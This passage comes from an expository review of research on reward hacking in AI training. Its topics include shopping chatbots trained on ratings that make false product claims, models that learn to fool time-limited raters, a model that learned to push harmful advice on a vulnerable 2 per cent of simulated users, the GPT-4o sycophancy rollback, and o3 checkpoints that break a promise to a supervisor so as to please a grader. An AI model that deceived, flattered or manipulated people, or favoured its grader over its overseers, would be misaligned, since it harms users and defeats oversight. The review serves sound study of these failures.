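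In one version, the judge compared the shops straight after the conversations. With partial hindsight, it first learned part of the result, such as whether the product met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it had all the information. The table gives results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction and true utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which a reward model scores new answers that the chatbot generates. DPO trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

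| Training | When the judge chose | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | End of conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | End of conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0, than to follow the advice of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings. As this training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because a chatbot that tries out new answers can find better ways to please the judge. Training on hindsight ratings raised utility above 0, but only to 0.18, far below the 1 that a customer gets from the cheapest suitable product.

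The third row gives the theory some support, because a small model's simulations removed most of the harm even though they were less accurate than a large model's. The researchers found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses. Ratings made at the end of the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while ratings made in hindsight raised utility.

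In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up from the same group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the table's information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. Before training on immediate ratings, a shopping chatbot based on Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 per cent of cases where the table didn't specify it, and in 11.8 per cent of cases where the table listed it as missing. After the training, the figures were 84.5 and 67.9 per cent.

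The training covered only selling products, but it also affected results outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original Llama-3-8b had an average accuracy of 44 per cent. The version trained on immediate ratings scored 43 per cent, and the version trained with hindsight scored 50 per cent.

### Two hundred shoppers

To test the finished chatbots, the researchers recruited 200 people in the United States through an online platform and gave each of them one shopping scenario, which took about five minutes. In each of the ten scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with partial hindsight.

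Participants could ask the chatbot about the required feature or the price, and saw answers it had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

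| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew how their purchases had turned out, people rated the two chatbots about equally. The difference of 0.05 is well within what chance would produce, so a shop relying on these ratings could not have told which chatbot was leading customers to buy the wrong product. The first rating had no significant correlation with how well the purchase turned out for the RLHF chatbot, but it did for the chatbot trained with hindsight, as one would expect if customers had accurate information when they gave their rating.

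The study is good evidence that the harm reaches real people as well as simulated ones. But the participants didn't spend their own money or take anything home. Everyone who asked the same question in the same scenario also saw the same answer, so the 200 participants provide evidence about only ten situations.

The researchers also checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a fair substitute for human judges. They had 30 people compare the two shops in each of ten training scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A judge that agreed with the majority only 80 per cent of the time would still agree in all ten about once in nine tries.

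### Harm that the customer never discovers

One of the paper's examples shows how a chatbot can get around partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Option A ($950) and option B ($770) both had adjustable racks. The table didn't specify whether option C ($584) did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it.

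The racks adjust, so this customer has no complaint, but B would have saved them $180. If C's racks don't adjust, the purchase has a utility of 770 / 950, or 0.81. *RLHS* describes the chatbot as withholding information, although what it said was also false. Partial hindsight leaves out facts about products the customer didn't buy, so training can still reward concealing those facts. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher, but shoppers seldom get that much information.

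Most chatbot training doesn't include even partial hindsight. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, points out that developers usually rely on preferences from single sessions because these are cheap to collect, and rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

Some users return to a conversation after acting on the advice, which gives an idea of what natural hindsight looks like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a language model to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

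Ratings were far below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and regretting it. This is partly a result of the method, since the signs of such harm often included expressions of regret. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, even though some had lost money or ended relationships because of the belief. Waiting longer for a rating doesn't help if the person never recognises the harm.

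### The disagreement with MONA

In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues reply to the hindsight proposal. They classify flattery and similar ways of pleasing a user as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't address. They object that ratings based on results can bring back multi-step reward hacking, as happened when a frozen model completed the loan reviewer's task. For future AI that is much more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight. Scalable oversight gives raters tools or AI assistance to judge work that would otherwise be too hard for them.

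Hindsight simulation resembles the construction that failed in the loan task. After the chatbot speaks, a simulated customer finishes the task, and the score depends on the outcome. The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, but the customer reads it, so the chatbot still has an incentive to influence the customer's decision. The designer wants this in the shop, because the chatbot's job is to help customers decide, but in the loan task, influencing the decision was how the agent made use of the applicant's nationality.

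| Behaviour | Score before the result is known | Score after the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says that television C can play 3D films when it can't | High, because the customer believes it | Low, because the film doesn't play |
| Loan reviewer's text covertly conveys nationality | No higher than for a neutral text | Higher, because the decision is more often correct |

In the first row, the result exposes the fault, because a customer who tries to watch a 3D film is testing the feature they wanted from the television. In the second row, the fault improves the result. A rater who sees that a loan decision was correct learns nothing about how the agent reached it, so the covert text looks better the longer the rater waits for evidence.

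So neither remedy works on the other's example. A shopping chatbot trained with MONA would still get the highest score for the false claim if raters saw only the conversation, because the claim takes just one reply. If the loan reviewer were trained on hindsight ratings, the covert text would still score highest, even with a one-step horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues have a good answer for this shop. A rater with access to the chatbot's product table would see that C's entry was blank and could mark the claim down before anyone bought anything. That would avoid the false claim without needing hindsight. *RLHS* compares immediate ratings with different amounts of hindsight, so it doesn't show how well a better-informed rater would have done without seeing the outcome. But other advice is harder to check than a product table. A rater can't look up whether an online course will lead to a job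 or whether a couple will be happier after a frank conversation, so the result may be the only good evidence.

The case for hindsight is strongest when people can recognise a bad result but have trouble predicting one, and when the agent can do little to interfere with the result or with the person judging it. The second condition can fail gradually. Heath describes a system that recommends videos or articles and slowly shifts its users' tastes towards whatever keeps them watching. Each recommendation looks harmless. A user whose tastes have changed may be content in hindsight, so satisfaction surveys would not reveal the problem.

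MONA would remove the system's incentive to change people's tastes to earn later rewards, as long as the overseer doesn't just approve whatever holds users' attention. Heath considers this the main difficulty, because somebody has to define approval so that it reflects what is good for the user. The case for foresight is strongest when the overseer can judge whether a step is sensible but can't tell from a good result whether the agent cheated. It is also strong when a bad result would be too harmful to wait for and no accurate simulation is available.

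### Testing both on one task

Nobody appears to have tested the two arguments together. Heath comes closest with the learned overseer for Camera Dropbox, but that environment is a grid with two boxes and doesn't include a customer who could be misled.

A suitable experiment would need a task that allows both kinds of reward hacking. For example, a shopping chatbot could first write a short profile of the customer and then recommend a product using only that profile. The designers could forbid it from using the customer's nationality but generate the data so that nationality predicts which products people keep. The chatbot could then increase its reward by making false claims about products, by covertly encoding nationality in the profile, or both.

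Training the adviser with foresight and with hindsight ratings, each with a one-step and a full-episode horizon, would give four versions to compare. Hindsight would probably reduce the false claims and increase the use of nationality. The version with hindsight and a one-step horizon would be particularly informative. The profile's score could come from a frozen model's recommendation, as in the loan task, or from a rater who judges the profile before any purchase, with hindsight used only for the recommendation. The second option might avoid both faults, because a successful sale would not raise the profile's score.

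Developers can also use results without training on them. In the study of 200 shoppers, the second rating and the regret rate revealed a problem that didn't show up in the first rating. A shop that found a 64 per cent regret rate could give its raters the product table and keep training the chatbot on ratings made before the purchase. Results would still have some influence on the chatbot if the shop kept revising its instructions to raters until regret fell, but a person would have to decide what had gone wrong before each revision.

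## Whether models trained on ratings learn to mislead the raters

Customers in the shop couldn't see the product table, so a chatbot could mislead them with a simple false claim. Raters who can check an answer should be harder to fool. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people the means to check a model's answers and measured how often they misjudged those answers before and after the model was trained to earn good ratings.

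### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In the reading task, a small language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages, from the QuALITY benchmark, averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one, but the 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

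In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

The study compares three rewards for the same answer. The true reward is whether the answer is correct according to the benchmark. The human reward is the rater's verdict within the time limit. The training reward is an automatic score used in place of the raters' verdicts. If the automatic score has the same weaknesses as the raters, a model can exploit those weaknesses to raise its training and human rewards without becoming more accurate.

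For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. There were too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with a rater's verdict at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

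| Training reward | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

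The error rate rose for nine of the ten programmers and about three-quarters of the readers, although the raters had not become careless. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading model trained on ratings argued more consistently for its wrong answers than the original did, and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer. The original gave a loose argument about publishers' savings, while the trained version added made-up statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree.

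The programming model trained on ratings wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

When the researchers trained models on correctness itself, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers fooled raters far less often. That suggests the flawed training rewards caused the misleading answers. Each answer is a single step, so shortening the horizon would have made no difference.

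### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally wanted to build on this study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report running the study's code for the reading task with the general reward model and finding the same pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Even before this training, the model had answered B to 88.5 per cent of the questions.

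The cause was in the code, which cut each story to under 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a more capable language model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o judged that 88.6 per cent of the training stories and 86.4 per cent of the validation stories did not, so in most cases the model could only guess.

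The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. A model trained this way can hardly learn to be accurate, and it isn't penalized for inventing evidence.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not process such long texts. They also changed the prompts, for example by having the model reason before it chose an answer. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the missing and shortened stories.

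| Set-up | Accuracy | Did accuracy fall as the reward rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Stayed near 50% | Yes, slightly |
| New model and prompts, story missing or shortened | Stayed close to chance | No |
| New model and prompts, full story | Rose from 49% to 72% | No |

The bottom row reverses the original finding, at least for accuracy. (A training curve in the same paper runs from 36 to 70 per cent.) The difference between the bottom two rows shows how much the full story helped.

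The middle row is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking, but accuracy did not fall in this run even though the information was still missing, so the new model or the new prompts must have made some difference. Flat accuracy also does not prove that the model had stopped misleading anyone. A model that guesses between two answers is already near 50 per cent accuracy, so it can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Testing whether that happened would require human raters.

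Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, which had produced the highest rater error, though that reward model had not seen the stories either. For the programming task, they checked the code but did not repeat the training. The code cut off 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

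In a reply published with an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They had withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They still considered the deception unintended because nobody had instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it, but they accepted that researchers could disagree about what counts as unintended.

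The reply's argument about intentions is reasonable, but its argument about realism is less convincing, because a rater with three minutes can search a story for a quotation and a judge without the story cannot. The original paper also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning that the reward model was not given the story.

The human measurements are still useful because the raters had the passage, yet accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had trained against a judge without it. But the reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming results are better evidence, since a model could realistically satisfy a hurried rater with a program that passes two easy tests and fails the rest.

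### Learning which users to mislead

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They point out that this has already happened in commercial products, through feedback from users instead of paid raters. Carroll helped study this kind of feedback in an earlier paper.

A model usually knows little about a paid rater, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to use that information. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated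 ones.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hiding that the booking system had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the harmful choice and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
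| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The model behaved well in most of these conversations at first, but learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking case, as with the software installer's log, the user can't see the failed attempts.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so in another version of the therapy task, most users gave good ratings to sensible advice and only a minority rewarded harmful advice. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

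Suppose most users rate sensible advice 0.9 and harmful advice 0.1, while the vulnerable 2 per cent rate sensible advice 0.2 and harmful advice 0.9. Training would then reward a model for giving harmful advice only to the vulnerable users.

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.886 |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
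| Harmful advice for vulnerable users only | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.900 |

Targeting vulnerable users scores highest, but it raises average satisfaction by only 0.014. A developer watching that average would see a slight improvement and have no reason to worry.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as before. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made them more misleading.

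The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, although nobody had trained the model on written reasoning. An overseer who reads such reasoning will more often find a justification for the advice than an admission that it is harmful.

Most of these failures can happen in a single reply, so a one-step horizon would not prevent them. The advice task might be an exception, because part of the benefit of persuading the user comes from the ratings they give after acting. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence about longer horizons.

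The study used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable people. It does not show how large that group is or how much they would reward bad advice. The researchers considered a trial with real users too expensive and ethically difficult. The results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

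### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting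 sycophancy.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

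The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces flattery, and a test that counts thumbs-ups then shows an improvement. The pre-purchase rating in the study of 200 shoppers had the same limitation.

OpenAI first changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, then restored the earlier model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its use of feedback, which would bring in some hindsight.

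The case is valuable because it involved a real product and real users. However, the only account of the training comes from the company responsible, and it includes no measurements of how much the behaviour changed.

### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

A model that earns good scores may have learned to do good work or to do whatever its grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. Turner's argument about agents that want high ratings did not cover models that are only trained on ratings.

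In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to tell the difference by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether the model's behaviour changed too. They instilled each new belief by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that treated it as fact. They didn't put the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise a test.

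For example, one copy of a model reads that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders want single ones. Another copy reads the opposite. The difference is

gap = rate of double marks when the grader wants them − rate when the leaders want them

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the leaders has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. The grader and the leaders must want different things, because a model that read only about the grader might start using double marks on the assumption that everyone else wanted them too.

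The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and did not include safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. Results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents set two of those three against each other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on these experiments, reports that the increase was clear on two of the main tests and mixed on two others.

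They also tested a choice with higher stakes than punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. In the other, they reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
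|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents did not teach the model to lie, because the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of them. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time, even though the leaders supposedly preferred a finished task. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model was trustworthy. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports for a regulator, the model's beliefs about the grader again made a small difference early in training and a large one later.

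To check the method, the researchers used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. They also trained three models, one to please users, one to please a grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

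The evidence for the trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents may be more convincing about one party than another, so comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable than the size of any single gap. The model in the promise test deceived a supervisor to satisfy a grader. That differs from deceiving the grader itself, though a model that pursues the grader's verdict has a reason to do both.

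Under action approval, an overseer still grades the model's actions. Nothing in these results suggests that one-step training would stop the model from learning to care about approval instead of the work.

### More time, better access and AI critics

Wen and colleagues gave everyone on a task the same time limit, so they did not measure the effect of extra time. Programmers used about nine of their ten minutes on average, so a longer limit alone would probably not have helped them much. Readers used the full three minutes and couldn't have finished the passage, so they had more to gain. The benchmark's answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that several readers with enough time can settle such questions. But extra time isn't always enough, since the people who missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries also had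 no time limit.

Extra time also helps less when raters cannot read the whole source. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who had no time limit but could not read the whole story. They had other help, including debates between models and a tool that checked quotations against the text. The reward model had neither, and training a model against it produced the answers that people judged worst.

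The clearest evidence for giving judges better access comes from Chandna and colleagues, who found that accuracy improved with the full story. But the judge was a reward model, not a person. The model that wrote the answers also received the full story, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the judge's access.

A quotation checker would also have helped with some of the tricks that Wen and colleagues found. It can flag invented quotations, but not genuine ones that the model takes out of context to support a wrong answer.

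For programs, the choice of tests may matter more than their number. The program that passed every test its rater wrote passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. If the rater had picked four of the benchmark's tests at random, the program would have had about a 1 in 200 chance (0.268⁴) of passing them all. An AI tool that suggested difficult inputs could therefore be more useful than another ten minutes spent testing simple ones.

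Wen and colleagues list other ways for AI to help raters, such as writing critiques of an answer or splitting a task into parts. They note that most studies of these aids had not tested them on errors that mislead people. This gap is serious because a critic that catches ordinary mistakes may miss the ones that remain after a model has been trained to satisfy raters.

Williams and colleagues tested something close to an AI critic by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove any it classified as harmful before training. It recognised most open encouragement of harm in the therapy and politics tasks, but often missed subtler manipulation in the booking and advice tasks. Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in many cases, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere.

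Filtering out the obvious cases did not always stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. In the therapy and politics tasks, it learned such behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for both users and critics to recognise as a trick.

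A critic that keeps learning may do better, as the monitor did when it trained alongside the agents with a forbidden tool. But Li and colleagues did not measure whether it made human raters more accurate.

People with more time and experience sometimes notice what other raters miss. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did so after spending much longer with the new GPT-4o than a user does before pressing a thumbs-up button.

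## Research proposals and assistants' plans judged before they are carried out

The programmers who rated code could run it, but someone judging a research proposal has only the text, because the experiments haven't been done yet. The value of evaluating plans therefore depends on how well people can tell from a plan whether it will work.

### Forty-three proposals put into practice

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out proposals that reviewers had already scored. The proposals came from an earlier study of new ways to prompt language models. Experts had written some, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Reviewers who didn't know which were which had scored the AI's proposals higher.

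In the new study, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a random proposal on one of them. Experts had written 19 of the proposals and the AI 24. The researchers had three months to carry out their proposals, spent an average of 103 hours doing so and wrote short papers on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

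| Average score out of 10 | Human proposals, before → after | AI proposals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI proposals' scores fell significantly more than those of the human proposals on all four measures. The AI proposals also ended up with lower scores, but chance could explain those final differences when each project counts once. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human proposals scored significantly higher on most measures, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because reviews of the same project are not independent.

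The reviewers had clearly overrated the AI proposals as a group. There is also little sign that they could tell better proposals from worse ones within each group. The correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI proposals and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement, the correlation among AI proposals was −0.32, so the ones reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores after they were carried out.

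These correlations are very uncertain because the study covered only 24 projects. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.4 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The true value behind the 0.17 could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. So the study rules out excellent forecasting by these reviewers, but it doesn't prove that their forecasts were worthless.

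### What the reviewers overlooked

Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One called a proposal exciting enough to publish if it brought significant improvements. After the experiments, nearly all of them took the results into account, some of which were poor.

Reviewers of the finished projects also criticised missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures of success and high computing requirements. A careful reader could have found some of these faults in the proposals, but the first reviewers rarely mentioned them.

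Another problem was that a proposal can promise expensive work that its author doesn't have to carry out. Six AI proposals called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results. The researchers who carried out the projects used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. A reviewer of one proposal had said that the native speakers' judgements could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised it for not having any. These six cases don't explain the main result, because AI proposals' scores still fell significantly more than those of human proposals when Si and colleagues left them out.

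Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the comparison between people and AI is weak evidence about current models. Reviewers would still have trouble forecasting even if the proposals had a better writer. However, all the proposals were about prompting, and reviewers may find other kinds of research easier or harder to predict.

### Training a model to write research plans

An agent trained on plan evaluations learns to write whatever plans the evaluator scores highly. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model this way without carrying out any of its plans. They point out that learning by trial and error would be slow and expensive in much of science, and could also be unethical in medicine.

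The grading criteria came from published papers. One language model read each paper and described up to three research goals, including the constraints the researchers had faced. For each goal, it listed 15 features a valid plan must have. A second model cut each list to ten and kept the best goal from each paper.

One of these goals was to design a system that improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Some of its criteria repeated requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others reflected the paper's solution, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The model writing the plan saw the goal but not the criteria.

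The grader was a frozen copy of the model before training, Qwen3-30B. It had the criteria and a sample solution, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. For each criterion, it found the relevant part of the plan and checked it against seven general guidelines, which covered faults such as vagueness, overlooked problems and wasted effort. A criterion counted as met only if the grader found no violations. The reward was

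(criteria met / all criteria) − penalty

A plan lost 1 point if it was longer than 750 words or lacked the required markers. A plan that met eight of the ten criteria therefore earned 0.8, or −0.2 if it was too long. Without a length limit, training had made the plans much longer, because a long plan is more likely to touch on every criterion and AI graders tend to favour length.

To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans by the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair.

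| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which meets the requirements better? | 77.1% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The plans became more thorough but also more complicated, probably because the grader was bad at judging cost and effort. As training went on, the grader rated the plans as more and more efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in the training, rated them as less efficient.

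After about 120 training steps, the graders' overall scores also began to diverge, with the training grader's scores rising faster than Claude's. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

The padding is single-step reward hacking, so a shorter horizon would not have prevented it. A stronger grader revealed it here, but a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as a grader.

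### What a plan's score can detect

A grader with a list of criteria can notice that a plan ignores a constraint, lacks a control group or contradicts itself, but it has much more trouble telling whether the plan's central idea is right. Suppose one plan meets nine of ten criteria but depends on a method with a 20 per cent chance of working, while another meets seven and depends on a method with a 60 per cent chance. The first plan scores higher, 0.9 against 0.7, although the second is three times as likely to succeed.

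A plan's score can be a poor guide to whether it would work, as an experiment with a smaller model shows. Goel and colleagues had a language model summarise each paper's own solution as a plan. Claude judged that these summaries met 24.1 per cent of the criteria, compared with 29.7 per cent for plans by the trained small model. The summaries described published research and the plans were untested, but the summaries left out many details, and Claude could grade only what was written.

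The criteria can also penalise a good plan for differing from the paper they came from. Experts considered 84 per cent of the criteria necessary for a good plan, so roughly one in six may require something a good plan does not need.

The experts' preference for the trained model's plans is better evidence than the automatic score. When asked which plan would lead to better results, they favoured the trained model's in 73.4 per cent of their answers, but this is the kind of forecast that misled the reviewers in the execution study.

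Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the records of past research to predict results. Its score for a new plan would be based on real outcomes and available before the plan is carried out, and the agent writing the plan couldn't tamper with experiments that were already finished. But the agent could still learn to write plans that resemble successful ones.

### Choosing between safety proposals

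An overseer with too many plans to read might ask a model to choose the best ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how often models could pick the research proposal that experienced AI safety researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

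Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 per cent across all the revised judgements. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with that judgement 68 per cent of the time.

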